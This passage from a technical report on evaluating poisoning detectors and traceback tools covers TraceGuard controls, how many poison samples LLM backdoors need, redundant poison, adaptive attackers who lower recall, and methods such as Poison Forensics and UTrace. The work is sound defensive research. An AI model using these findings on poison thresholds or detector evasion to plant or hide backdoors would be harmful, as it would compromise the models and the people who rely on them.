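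### Oracle removal at the same size

Ordinary oracle removal removes all the poison and nothing else. In the 50,000-sample example, it removes 500 samples while the detector removes 3,165, so the two retrained models also differ in how much clean data they saw. A matched-size oracle removes the 500 poison samples and 2,665 random clean ones. The difference between its retrained model and the detector's then depends only on which samples each removed.

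If the poison exceeds the removal budget, the matched-size oracle removes only as much of it as the budget allows. If the attack survives that, the budget is too small, and a better ranking probably wouldn't help.

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with a matched-size oracle on five attacks, with one training run per condition. For all five, the attack success rate after TraceGuard's removal was within one percentage point of the rate after the oracle's removal.

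The oracle also helps to explain changes in clean performance. On MP-Nav, clean performance fell from 88.33% with nothing removed to 74.17% after TraceGuard's removal. It was 71.17% after the matched-size oracle's removal, and 69.67% after removing only the poison that TraceGuard flagged and keeping every clean sample. Removing the poison was enough to lower clean performance, even without losing the clean samples that TraceGuard flagged by mistake, so a perfect detector would have had the same problem.

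### TraceGuard against its controls

Li and colleagues ran most of these controls side by side on three attacks, with three training seeds each. The random and simple-score removals removed as many samples as TraceGuard. The oracle removed all the poison and no clean data. One of the attacks, BadCLIP, ties a pattern in an image to a target text while keeping the captions natural.

Attack success, with the standard deviation between runs:

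| Removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.37 ± 12.52% | 67.19 ± 3.51% | 88.67 ± 3.16% |
| Random samples | 28.36 ± 22.41% | 57.51 ± 2.60% | 88.80 ± 1.80% |
| Samples chosen by a simple score | 26.76 ± 10.31% | 61.95 ± 3.44% | 87.87 ± 3.01% |
| Samples flagged by TraceGuard | 1.61 ± 0.32% | 0.06 ± 0.00% | 4.20 ± 1.91% |
| All poison | 1.27 ± 0.05% | 0.06 ± 0.00% | 5.60 ± 1.11% |

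The clearest result is for BadCLIP++, where both equal-size controls left attack success above 87%, about the same as with nothing removed, while TraceGuard cut it to 4.20%. TraceGuard removed 5% of this dataset, so the random control would have removed only about 5% of the poison.

On BadCLIP, random removal lowered attack success by almost 10 points, to 57.51%, while TraceGuard's removal lowered it to 0.06%. A fair estimate of the effect of TraceGuard's choice of samples is therefore about 57 points, rather than the 67 points measured against no removal.

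Text-Guided Backdoor shows why one random removal may not be enough. The standard deviation was 22.41 points, so a single run could easily have come out 20 points above or below the average. By chance, a random removal could have seemed to work almost as well as TraceGuard.

The share of achievable suppression can use the random removal as its starting point:

(success after random removal − success after removing the flagged set) / (success after random removal − success after oracle removal)

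This gives 99% for Text-Guided Backdoor, 100% for BadCLIP and 102% for BadCLIP++. These are good results, but TraceGuard finds at least 99% of the poison in all three attacks. They don't cover a case like ToxicTextCLIP, where TraceGuard misses enough poison for the attack to still work.

Clean performance in the same runs was:

| Removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
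| Nothing | 39.46% | 58.00% | 98.13% |
| Random samples | 39.82% | 58.15% | 95.47% |
| Samples chosen by a simple score | 37.16% | 57.95% | 98.47% |
| Samples flagged by TraceGuard | 50.32% | 58.31% | 94.53% |
| All poison | 51.58% | 57.99% | 94.07% |

Text-Guided Backdoor had damaged the model's clean performance, and removing the poison raised it by about 11 points. Removing random samples did not, so the improvement didn't come from training on a smaller dataset. On BadCLIP++, clean performance fell by 3.6 points after TraceGuard's removal and by 4.1 points when only the poison was removed. The average after random removal was also lower, but its standard deviation was 5.08 points, so it is weak evidence that removing random samples did any harm.

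### The OLMo 2 preference data

Controls also matter when nobody planted the bad data. Xiao and Aranguri used a probe to rank OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs by how closely they matched the harmful behaviour, then removed the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels.

Their largest reported effect from changing individual pairs is a 78% reduction in harmful responses, from switching 30,000 pairs. This compares the resulting rate of 1.66% with the 7.63% baseline. But switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Against that control, the reduction is:

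(4.96 − 1.66) / 4.96 = 67%

Put another way, switching any 30,000 pairs cut the harmful rate by about 35%, and choosing them with the probe cut what was left by another 67%. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

| Change | Top-ranked pairs | Random pairs | Reduction against baseline | Reduction against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.78% | 33% | 24% |
| Remove 12,000 | 3.30% | 8.18% | 57% | 60% |
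| Remove 30,000 | 2.86% | 6.67% | 63% | 57% |
| Switch 3,000 | 6.38% | 7.68% | 16% | 17% |
| Switch 12,000 | 6.33% | 5.16% | 17% | −23% |
| Switch 30,000 | 1.66% | 4.96% | 78% | 67% |

Comparing against random removal makes some results look better and others worse. Removing the 12,000 top-ranked pairs looks slightly better against random removal than against the baseline, but only because the harmful rate after that random removal was higher than the baseline rate. The increase was probably noise between training runs, which the published intervals don't include.

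The harmful rate shows no trend with size across the three random removals, so averaging them is reasonable and gives 7.21%. Compared with this average, removing the top 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs reduces the harmful rate by 29%, 54% and 60%. Averaging wouldn't work for switching, because switching more random pairs lowered the rate.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried a more obvious ranking, in which a language model rated how toxic each response was and the pairs whose favoured response was much more toxic than the rejected one came first. Removing the top 3,000 pairs by this ranking lowered the harmful rate to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for the probe's top 3,000. At 30,000 pairs the probe did better, with 2.86% against 3.61%. The probe clearly beats random removal, but judging the text alone achieves most of the same reduction while removing far fewer pairs. The probe's main advantage may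 be cost, since ranking the whole dataset took about $30 of computing, compared with $500 for the language-model judge.

Xiao and Aranguri ran one further test, without a random control. They identified the language models whose favoured responses appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four most over-represented models. They repeated this for several ways of ranking the pairs. The best result was a harmful rate of 1.17%, which was 85% below the baseline and lower than any result from removing or switching individual pairs.

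These removals were very large. In the best case, the four models had supplied the favoured response in 92,622 pairs, so the removal took out at least 24% of the dataset. The size also varied between rankings:

| Ranking used to choose the four models | Pairs removed, at least | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match to any one example of the behaviour | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Probe | 99,004 | 2.33% |
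| Language-model judge | 32,099 | 3.03% |
| Gradient similarity | 49,159 | 3.28% |

The two largest removals gave the two lowest rates, so some of the difference could come from the amount of data removed rather than the choice of models. A suitable control would remove every pair involving four randomly chosen models that had supplied about as many responses, then retrain in the same way.

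## Why detection scores and removal results can disagree

TraceGuard found 91.33% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack but left the attack about as strong as before. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained models on several versions of the data. They ran the same test on TokenSwap, an attack on image-captioning models, where TraceGuard's recall was almost the same, at 92.13%.

| Samples removed | Attack success, ToxicTextCLIP | Attack success, TokenSwap |
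|---|---|---|
| None | 81.16% | 76.80% |
| Random clean samples | 94.42% | 73.80% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.72% | 6.27% |
| Only the poison TraceGuard flagged | 78.98% | 6.53% |
| All poison | 1.55% | 1.13% |

Removing the flagged poison worked against TokenSwap nearly as well as removing all the poison, but had almost no effect on ToxicTextCLIP. Clean performance could not be used to tell whether the ToxicTextCLIP attack had survived, because it stayed between 81% and 85% in all five conditions.

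The recall figures Li and colleagues report for different filters all correspond to whole numbers of samples out of 900 for ToxicTextCLIP and out of 1,500 for TokenSwap. If the poison sets were those sizes, TraceGuard missed 78 ToxicTextCLIP samples and 118 TokenSwap samples, yet TokenSwap was the attack that failed.

Each figure in the table comes from one training run, and results can vary widely between runs. With nothing removed, ToxicTextCLIP succeeded 93.1% of the time in Li and colleagues' main comparison and 81.16% in this test. After TraceGuard's removal, TokenSwap succeeded 39.2% of the time in the main comparison and 6.27% in this test. Li and colleagues suggest that losing clean samples also affected attack success, which was 91.72% after removing everything flagged and 78.98% after removing only the flagged poison. But that gap is about as large as the one between the two ToxicTextCLIP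 runs on the full data. The 77-point drop when the last ToxicTextCLIP poisons were removed is much larger than any of these differences.

### How attack success depends on the number of poison samples

Attack success typically stays near zero until the data contains enough poison, then rises steeply and levels off. Souly and colleagues looked for this threshold in language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They used 100, 250 or 500 poison documents and three training seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

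Souly and colleagues counted their gibberish backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The threshold was therefore between 100 and 250 documents, even though the amount of clean data varied widely.

Fine-tuning takes less compute, so they could measure more of the curve there. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and ran five experiments for each combination of clean and poison data. This equation fits the results:

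attack success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poison samples. The equation gives these success rates:

| Poison samples | 1,000 samples in total | 100,000 samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

The number of poison samples matters much more than their share of the data. Twenty samples are 2% of the smaller dataset and 0.02% of the larger one, but the predicted success rates are only 12 points apart. If poison makes up 0.1% of each dataset, the smaller one has a single poison sample and the attack almost never works, while the larger one has 100 and the attack works 86% of the time. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit about as well, so it isn't safe to use this one far outside the range they tested.

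In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that one attack's success depended on the poison's share of the data, not on the number of poison samples. With such an attack, every clean sample that a detector removes by mistake makes the remaining poison slightly more effective.

The poison's share of the remaining data may also have mattered for ToxicTextCLIP. If there were 900 poison samples, CLIPScore filtering missed 57 and VDC missed 56, yet only CLIPScore filtering weakened the attack. VDC also removed 31% of the clean samples, compared with 4% for CLIPScore filtering, so the poison's share was about 1.4 times as high after VDC. It was equally high after TraceGuard, which also failed to weaken the attack. The share therefore fits these three results better than the count does. However, Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs for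 this comparison, so the pattern could be chance.

#### The threshold depends on training

The number of samples an attack needs also depends on how the model is trained. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 samples with a backdoor that makes it answer in German. At the highest learning rate they tried, 20 poison samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, but at the lowest it took 90. If a detector finds half of 100 poison samples and those are removed, the remaining 50 should give a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate but not at the lowest, although recall is 50% in both cases.

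Later training can hide the effect of missed poison. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these samples brought attack success below 30%. An evaluator who measures attack success only after this kind of training might conclude that a detector found enough of the poison, when the later training caused most of the drop. It is therefore best to measure attack success both before and after later training.

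### When a few points of recall decide the outcome

Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 poison samples, and the attack works only if at least 100 remain in the training data. A detector with 85% recall leaves 150, so the attack still works after they are removed. A detector with recall just six points higher, at 91%, leaves 90, so the attack fails.

If K is the number of poison samples and c is the smallest number that makes the attack work, a detector has to exceed this recall:

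1 − c / K

| Poison samples planted | Recall needed if 100 are enough for the attack |
|---|---|
| 200 | More than 50% |
| 1,000 | More than 90% |
| 10,000 | More than 99% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

An attacker who can plant more poison can therefore defeat a better detector without making any individual sample harder to find.

Real attacks don't have such a sharp threshold, and 90 poison samples might still work in some training runs. An evaluator who planted the poison can measure how attack success changes with the number of poison samples by training on the clean data plus random subsets of the poison. With 900 poison samples, reasonable subset sizes would be 900, 450, 225, 112, 56 and 0. The steep part of the resulting curve needs the most repeats because results vary more there. Souly and colleagues usually ran their German backdoor experiments twice, but for two of the dataset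 sizes they added a third run at several poison counts in the steep part.

The evaluator can also use the curve to check whether the detector missed unusually strong or weak poison. The evaluator removes only the flagged poison, retrains, and compares attack success with the curve at the same number of remaining poison samples. If attack success is clearly above the curve, the missed samples are stronger than average. For ToxicTextCLIP, this would mean training with about 78 randomly chosen poison samples and checking whether attack success is still near 79%.

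### Redundant poison

When an attacker plants much more poison than the attack needs, the samples can substitute for one another. In the example with 1,000 poison samples and a threshold of 100, removing either half leaves 500 and changes almost nothing. Removing each half in a separate experiment would therefore make both halves look unimportant, even though removing them together stops the attack.

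Testing data sources separately can fail to identify the ones that contain poison. Suppose 200 poison samples are enough for an attack to work, and the training data contains 1,000, with 200 from each of five websites. Removing any one website leaves 800 poison samples, and removing any four leaves 200, so the attack still works in every case. An investigator who removed one website at a time would clear all five, although they supplied all the poison.

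Testing one sample at a time is even less informative. Removing a single poison sample leaves the other 999 in place, so each one appears to have no effect.

Redundancy also makes the measured effect of a set depend on the order of removal. For ToxicTextCLIP, removing the flagged poison first lowered attack success by about 2 points, and removing the missed poison afterwards lowered it by another 77. The larger drop doesn't show that the missed samples did nearly all the damage. If Li and colleagues had removed the missed samples first, more than 90% of the poison would have remained and the attack would probably have survived. The larger drop would then have come from removing the flagged samples.

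An investigator can avoid this problem by starting with a removal that stops the attack and then putting groups back one at a time. In the five-website example, the investigator would remove all five, confirm that the attack fails, and restore each website separately. The attack would return each time, because 200 poison samples are enough.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of samples is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops when the set is removed from the full training data. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when the set is added to clean data. A set can be either one without the other, as these examples with a threshold of 100 show:

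| Planted | Found by the detector | Remaining | Found set is necessary | Found set is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | No | Yes |
| 150 | 80 | 70 | Yes | No |
| 150 | 30 | 120 | No | No |

An ordinary removal experiment tests only whether the attack needed the removed samples. In the second row, the removal seems to fail, although the detector found five times as much poison as the attack needed. In the third row, the removal succeeds, even though the samples the detector found couldn't have caused the attack by themselves.

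To test whether the flagged poison is sufficient to cause the attacker's intended behaviour, the evaluator adds the poison samples that the detector flagged to the clean version of the dataset and trains a model with the original recipe. The evaluator then trains a second model the same way, but replaces the added poison with an equal number of extra clean samples. If only the first model shows the behaviour, the flagged poison is sufficient. If the attacker altered existing samples, the evaluator replaces the originals with the flagged altered versions. This keeps the dataset the same size, so the second model can train on the clean version without extra samples.

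Necessity matters more for stopping the attack, while sufficiency matters more for checking whether the detector found working poison. If a set is sufficient but not necessary, the next step is to look for more poison like it. If the set is neither, the detector may have found too little poison, or poison that has no effect.

#### An early test of sufficiency

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ran an early sufficiency test on data that nobody had poisoned. They used keywords to filter openly harmful samples out of two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had given no fully harmful answers to their 520 harmful test requests, on 100 samples from one of the datasets. Some sets of 100 were random, and others contained the samples most similar to known harmful examples, either in the model's internal representations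 or in their gradients.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer, averaged over five training seeds:

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 selected by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 selected by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The selected samples were enough to weaken the model's safety training. On Alpaca, they did as much damage as 100 openly harmful samples, which gave a rate of 65.8%. The random samples show that fine-tuning on any 100 samples does some harm, but much less.

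The size of the effect depends on the model. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca samples selected by representation, the rate was 49.3%, against 34.2% for random samples. This gap was 15 points, compared with 58 points for the original model.

He and colleagues trained on each set alone, which doesn't show how the samples behave when mixed with a lot of other data. Training on all of Alpaca did less harm than training on the 100 selected samples. The other samples may have diluted the effect, but training also ran for five passes on the small sets and only one on the full dataset.

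He and colleagues also tested the samples at the bottom of the gradient ranking. In an early version, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca samples gave a harmful rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked. Comparing the top samples only with random ones would have made that ranking look good. After they changed the ranking to account for similarity to safe answers, the bottom samples gave 3.8% and the top ones 66.5%.

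Removing data with this ranking had much less effect when Reddy and colleagues used their own implementation of it. They dropped the top-ranked 20% of Tulu 3, and the success rate of a jailbreak attack changed by less than 3 points on each of four models. The remaining 80% may contain plenty of samples with a similar effect, which could explain the small change. But the two experiments also used different data, models and measures of harm, so the ranking may not have worked well on Tulu 3.

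### Low recall and a weaker attack

Finding only part of the poison may also weaken an attack a lot if the attacker planted barely enough for it to work. In the equation for Llama, 30 poison samples in a dataset of 100,000 give a success rate of 76%. Removing 10 of them cuts the rate to 49%, and removing 20 cuts it to 7%. If the attacker had planted 200, removing two thirds of them would have made almost no difference.

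A large fall after low recall can also point to a problem with the test. Li and colleagues compared four filters on TrojVLM, an attack on models that generate text about images:

| Filter | Recall | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Detect-CLIP | 4.30% | 69.92 points |
| CLIPScore filtering | 6.64% | 35.94 points |
| VDC | 18.36% | 17.19 points |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 69.92 points |

Detect-CLIP weakened the attack as much as TraceGuard did while leaving more than 95% of the poison in the data. Among the three filters with low recall, the ones that found more poison weakened the attack less. This is hard to explain if removing poison is what weakened the attack. The loss of clean samples or variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. Removing the same number of samples at random and training with several seeds could distinguish between the two.

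Different baselines can also make detection scores and removal results appear to disagree. On a simple patch backdoor, attack success fell by 62.5 points with Detect-CLIP, which found 4.8% of the poison, and by 37.5 points with TraceGuard, which found all of it. Li and colleagues measured each fall against a matched run without the defence, and these baselines must have varied widely. Attack success was at most 10% after TraceGuard's removal, so its baseline was below 50%. With VDC, attack success fell by 87.5 points, so its baseline was at least 87.5%.

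The changes for these filters are also all multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that the test had only eight cases and that one changed answer moved the result by 12.5 points. Detect-CLIP's result on this attack is therefore poor evidence that removing a few poison samples was enough.

### Clean samples that contribute to the behaviour

A detector can also reduce a behaviour by removing clean samples. Reddy and colleagues made SafeTulu by removing about 188,000 samples from Tulu 3, a dataset that nobody is known to have poisoned. Models trained on SafeTulu were harder to jailbreak.

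Suppose an evaluator plants 1,000 poison samples in Tulu 3 to make a model easier to jailbreak, then uses gradient scores to choose 1,000 samples to remove. Even if none of the removed samples are poison, the jailbreak rate may still fall, because many ordinary samples in the dataset also make the model easier to jailbreak. The evaluator could then mistake a general improvement in safety for successful poison detection.

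Splitting the flagged set by its true labels helps to separate the two effects:

| Removed from the poisoned data | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Flagged poison only | The effect of the poison that the detector found |
| Flagged clean samples only | The effect of its false positives |
| Everything flagged | The combined effect |

If removing the flagged clean samples causes most of the fall, the detector may be a useful safety filter, but the result is a poor measure of how well it finds poison. Removing the flagged clean and poisoned samples together may have a smaller or larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, because the effect of removing some samples depends on what else is in the data.

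False positives can also make the attack stronger, because a detector might remove refusals that were helping to protect the model. Removing only the flagged clean samples would reveal this effect as well.

Removing harmful clean samples can reduce the behaviour below the level that remains after oracle removal, since the oracle removes only planted poison. The share of achievable suppression would then exceed 100%. To check whether this is noise, the evaluator can repeat the removal of flagged clean samples with several seeds and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random clean samples.

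### Attackers who know how the detector works

An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to lower its recall. Whether this helps them depends on how well the altered poison still works, so the evaluator needs attack success with and without filtering as well as recall. Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against seven altered versions of each of three attacks, with three training seeds per version:

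| Attack | Versions | Success without filtering | TraceGuard's recall | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 3 | 86–87% | 100% | 4–9% |
| BadCLIP++ | 4 | 3–9% | 1% for two, 99.67% for two | 9–11% |
| MP-Nav | 3 | 95% | 100% | 0.67% |
| MP-Nav | 4 | 2–4% | 75–80% | About 1% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 7 | 12–34% | 13–29% | 12–30% |

In six versions of BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the attack stayed strong but TraceGuard still found all the poison. In the other eight, the changes nearly destroyed the attack. Four of these eight were the versions of BadCLIP++ with the largest difference in recall. Attack success after filtering was about 10% in all four, whether filtering found 1% of the poison or almost all of it, because the attack was already so weak.

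TraceGuard had 100% recall on the original version of Text-Guided Backdoor, and filtering lowered attack success from 26.46% to 1.55%. Recall was below 30% on all seven altered versions, and in four of them average attack success was higher after filtering than before. The two altered versions with the highest recall also had the highest attack success after filtering, at about 29% and 30%. Their standard deviations were 20 and 11 points, so this order could be chance, but there is no sign that finding more of the poison helped in the altered versions.

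These results cover only the changes that Li and colleagues tried. Despite TraceGuard's strong results on BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, a more capable attacker might find versions of either attack that escape detection and still work.

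## Evaluating traceback from a model failure to training data

A traceback tool's output covers only the failure it starts from, so the evaluator has to compare that output with the poison that caused the failure rather than with all the poison in the data.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the traceback task and defined it as finding the poisoned samples responsible for a given failure. Suppose two attackers poison the same training set, one with 300 samples and the other with 200. An investigator gives the tool a failure from the first attack, and the tool flags exactly the first attacker's 300 samples. Its recall is 100% when scored as a traceback tool, but only 60% when scored as a detector of all poisoned samples. For traceback, flagging any of the other 200 would have been a mistake.

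Each failure works like a query to a search engine, and a test needs many of them, but they aren't all independent. For each backdoor they tested, Shan and colleagues planted 10 versions with different target labels and took 100 failures from each. Because the 1,000 queries come from only 10 versions of the attack, they give weaker evidence about new attacks than 1,000 separate tests would.

### Scoring a ranked answer

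If the tool returns a flagged set, the evaluator can calculate precision and recall for each failure and average each over all failures. If it returns a ranking, common measures are mean average precision (mAP) and mean reciprocal rank (mRR). mAP is the average precision for each failure, averaged over all failures. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, and mRR is its average over all failures.

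In this example, a tool ranks five training samples for each of three failures, and two of the five are the poison responsible:

| Failure | Ranking, from first to last | Average precision | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poison, clean, poison, clean, clean | (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| B | Clean, poison, poison, clean, clean | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| C | Poison, clean, clean, clean, poison | (1/1 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.70 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
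| Mean | | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Failure C gets a perfect reciprocal rank even though the second poison sample comes last. Reciprocal rank is fine for an investigator who needs only one lead, such as a poison sample whose supplier they can look up. mAP is more useful to someone who wants to remove all the poison.

mAP and mRR both rise with the number of correct answers, even for a random ranking. If one of ten candidates is correct, a random ranking has an expected score of 0.29 on both measures. If four are correct, its expected mAP is 0.53 and its expected mRR is 0.63. An evaluator should therefore report the chance level next to the score, especially when the list is short.

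### Clearing innocent samples in groups

A single poison sample usually has too little effect to measure, so Shan and colleagues search for groups. Their method, also called Poison Forensics, starts with the whole training set under suspicion and clears part of it at a time:

1. For each training sample, compute how the weights in the model's final layer would change if the model had to forget that sample. Forgetting means giving every class the same probability.
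2. Split the samples into two clusters, so that samples with similar changes end up together.
3. For each cluster, make a copy of the model that has approximately forgotten it. This takes some fine-tuning, with equal probabilities as the goal for the cluster and the usual labels for everything else.
4. Give the copy the input that caused the failure. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, clear the cluster.
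5. Split the remaining samples and repeat until there is nothing more to clear. Whatever remains is the flagged set.

In symbols, a cluster is innocent if:

loss(original model, failure) ≥ loss(model without the cluster, failure)

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. For BadNets, a simple backdoor, on CIFAR-10, the loss averaged 0.09 in the original model (a probability of about 91% for the wrong answer), 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster (about 98%) and 6.91 after unlearning a poison cluster (about 0.1%). Removing innocent samples raises the probability of the wrong answer because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data.

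This test depends on the clustering. If each cluster contained half of a redundant poison set, the attack could still work after one half was removed, and the method might wrongly label samples that contributed to the failure as harmless. Shan and colleagues tried to cause this error by splitting the poison from Trojan, another backdoor attack, into two separate groups. They couldn't move the groups far apart, and precision and recall stayed at about 97% or higher.

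They tested six types of attack in nine combinations of attack and dataset. The 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall in their summary are the lowest across these combinations, and the averages are 99.3% and 98.0%. The table compares some of the results with those of detectors they adapted for traceback. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Attack and dataset | Poison Forensics | Adapted detector |
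|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5%, 98.9% | Neural Cleanse: 98.7%, 96.6% |
| Eyeglasses as a trigger, face photos | 99.5%, 97.1% | Spectral signatures: 43.2%, 67.4% |
| Backdoor in a malware classifier | 99.2%, 98.2% | Spectral signatures: 2.1%, 15.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 98.4%, 96.8% | Deep k-NN: 36.1%, 74.3% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 96.8% | Deep k-NN: 49.3%, 53.9% |

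Deep k-NN's precision of 36% or 49% on these attacks is well above chance, because they used fewer poison samples than the image backdoors, which poisoned 10% of the data. Shan and colleagues are too harsh in describing the results as similar to random guessing, though precision this low would still be a poor basis for blaming anyone.

They also checked whether the poison their method missed had contributed to the attack. For the eyeglasses backdoor, removing the missed samples and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by 0.08 percentage points, while removing the same number of poison samples at random lowered it by 1.02 points. The missed samples were therefore weaker than average, and some of the lost recall came from poison that had very little effect on the attack. Random poison samples are the right control because random training samples would have been mostly clean.

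An attacker who knew the traceback method could weaken it only slightly without also weakening the attack. When Shan and colleagues disguised the Trojan poison as ordinary data, attack success fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while precision fell to 95.9% and recall to 96.7%. They calculated precision and recall only from successful attacks, since a failed attack leaves nothing to trace.

### Influence scores and unbalanced data

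Another approach scores every training sample by how strongly it pushed the model towards the failure. TracIn, an older method, does this by comparing gradients. If training on a sample and training on the failed input would change the weights in the same direction, the sample gets a high score. But the score also depends on the size of each gradient. A sample that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so it can get a low score even if its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the failed input's.

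In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the effect of size by using cosine similarity, which measures only direction. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, write the resulting score, called GAS, in a form equivalent to:

score(sample, failure) = sum over saved checkpoints of [learning rate × cosine similarity of the two gradients]

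The checkpoints are copies of the model from different points in training, so a sample that mattered early can get a high score even if its gradient is no longer similar at the end.

Both GAS and Poison Forensics can go wrong when some classes are much larger than others. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* tested them on 20,431 CIFAR-10 images with very uneven class sizes. The attacker put a trigger on 10% of the images and gave them the label of a large class.

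| Method | Clean samples flagged | Poison missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 18.9% | 0% | 37% |
| GAS with an added cutoff | 19.1% | 0% | 37% |
| FLForensics with one input | 19.4% | 0% | 36% |
| FLForensics with two inputs | 0.8% | 0.5% | 93% |

The precision column follows from the other two columns and the 10% poison rate. On the balanced CIFAR-10 data, Poison Forensics had a precision of 99.5% against a backdoor with the same poison rate.

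This is probably because ordinary samples from the target class also push the model towards the attacker's label. Suppose a picture of a cat contains the trigger and the model labels it "car". The poisoned samples taught the model to do this, but every real car picture in the training data also made "car" a slightly more likely answer.

FLForensics, the new method in the paper, corrects for this by scoring each sample twice, once against the failed input and once against a comparison input that the attacker didn't target. The comparison input has the same label but can be random noise. Real car pictures should score high both times, while poison should score high only against the failed input. Without the comparison input, FLForensics did no better than the two older methods, which is good evidence that the comparison explains its better results.

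This result comes from one attack on one dataset, and the researchers were testing their own method. GAS only ranks samples, so they had to add a clustering step to choose the cutoff, and a different cutoff might have flagged fewer clean samples. An evaluator can check for the problem by making the target class large in some tests and reporting the false positive rate for each class.

### Failures with no poison behind them

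Models make mistakes even without poisoned data, and an investigator usually doesn't know in advance whether poison caused a given failure. A tool that only ranks training samples will return suspect samples for every failure. A test therefore needs negative queries, which are failures where the correct answer is that no planted sample was the cause.

Poison Forensics can classify a failure as unrelated to poison in its first round. Shan and colleagues expect an ordinary mistake to depend on fine details of the model, so making the model forget either of two large clusters of training data should disturb the mistake. The method makes this classification when it can't rule out either cluster as the source. They tested it on 100 ordinary mistakes for each classification task and on four evasion attacks, which alter an input after training to fool the model. It classified every case correctly.

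A tool that raises no false alarms in 100 cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The sample needs to be large because ordinary mistakes may greatly outnumber attacks. FLForensics recognised 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. If it kept those rates where one failure in 100 comes from poison, then out of 10,000 failures it would identify 96 of the 100 attacks but also raise 198 false alarms. About a third of its alarms would be real.

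Some of the negative queries should come from models trained on poisoned data. These are a harder test because the tool could wrongly attribute an unrelated mistake to the poisoned samples. It also helps to include attacks that barely work. In one such test, with a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time. FLForensics missed all the malicious participants and flagged an eighth of the benign ones.

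### Tracing a failure to a contributor

FLForensics was built for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates while keeping their data private. It therefore outputs a list of participants. Most of the tests used 100 participants, 20 of them malicious.

An evaluator can run a removal experiment on participants too. In one test on CIFAR-10, FLForensics found 18 of the 20 malicious participants and flagged no innocent ones. Retraining without the flagged participants cut attack success from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%. The researchers chose this case because it had one of the highest miss rates, so it is a fairly demanding test. But the attack was weak even before the removal, and a comparison with removing 18 random participants would have made the result more convincing.

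#### From sample scores to contributor scores

Rose and colleagues studied a related setting, where data owners train a model together under encryption. Their method, UTrace, computes a GAS score for each of a contributor's samples and averages the k highest scores. Averaging all the scores would hide the poison if it made up only 0.1% of the contributor's data. In their experiments, k = 32 worked well for several attacks, while values below 16 gave worse results.

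UTrace was tested with ten attacks on four datasets of images, film reviews and malware. There were usually ten contributors, one to four of them malicious. The threshold for flagging a contributor came from scores computed for the ordinary mistakes of models trained on clean data. It was set so that it would flag an innocent contributor 0.1% of the time.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for UTrace and an older approach. The older approach makes the model approximately unlearn one contributor's data at a time and checks whether the failure goes away. "Found" is the share of malicious contributors above the threshold.

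| Attack | Malicious contributors | UTrace mAP | UTrace found | Unlearning mAP | Unlearning found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 1.00 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 100% |
| BadNets | 4 | 1.00 | 95.5% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 1 | 0.98 | 72.2% | 1.00 | 92.1% |
| Subpopulation | 4 | 0.99 | 24.0% | 0.98 | 1.6% |
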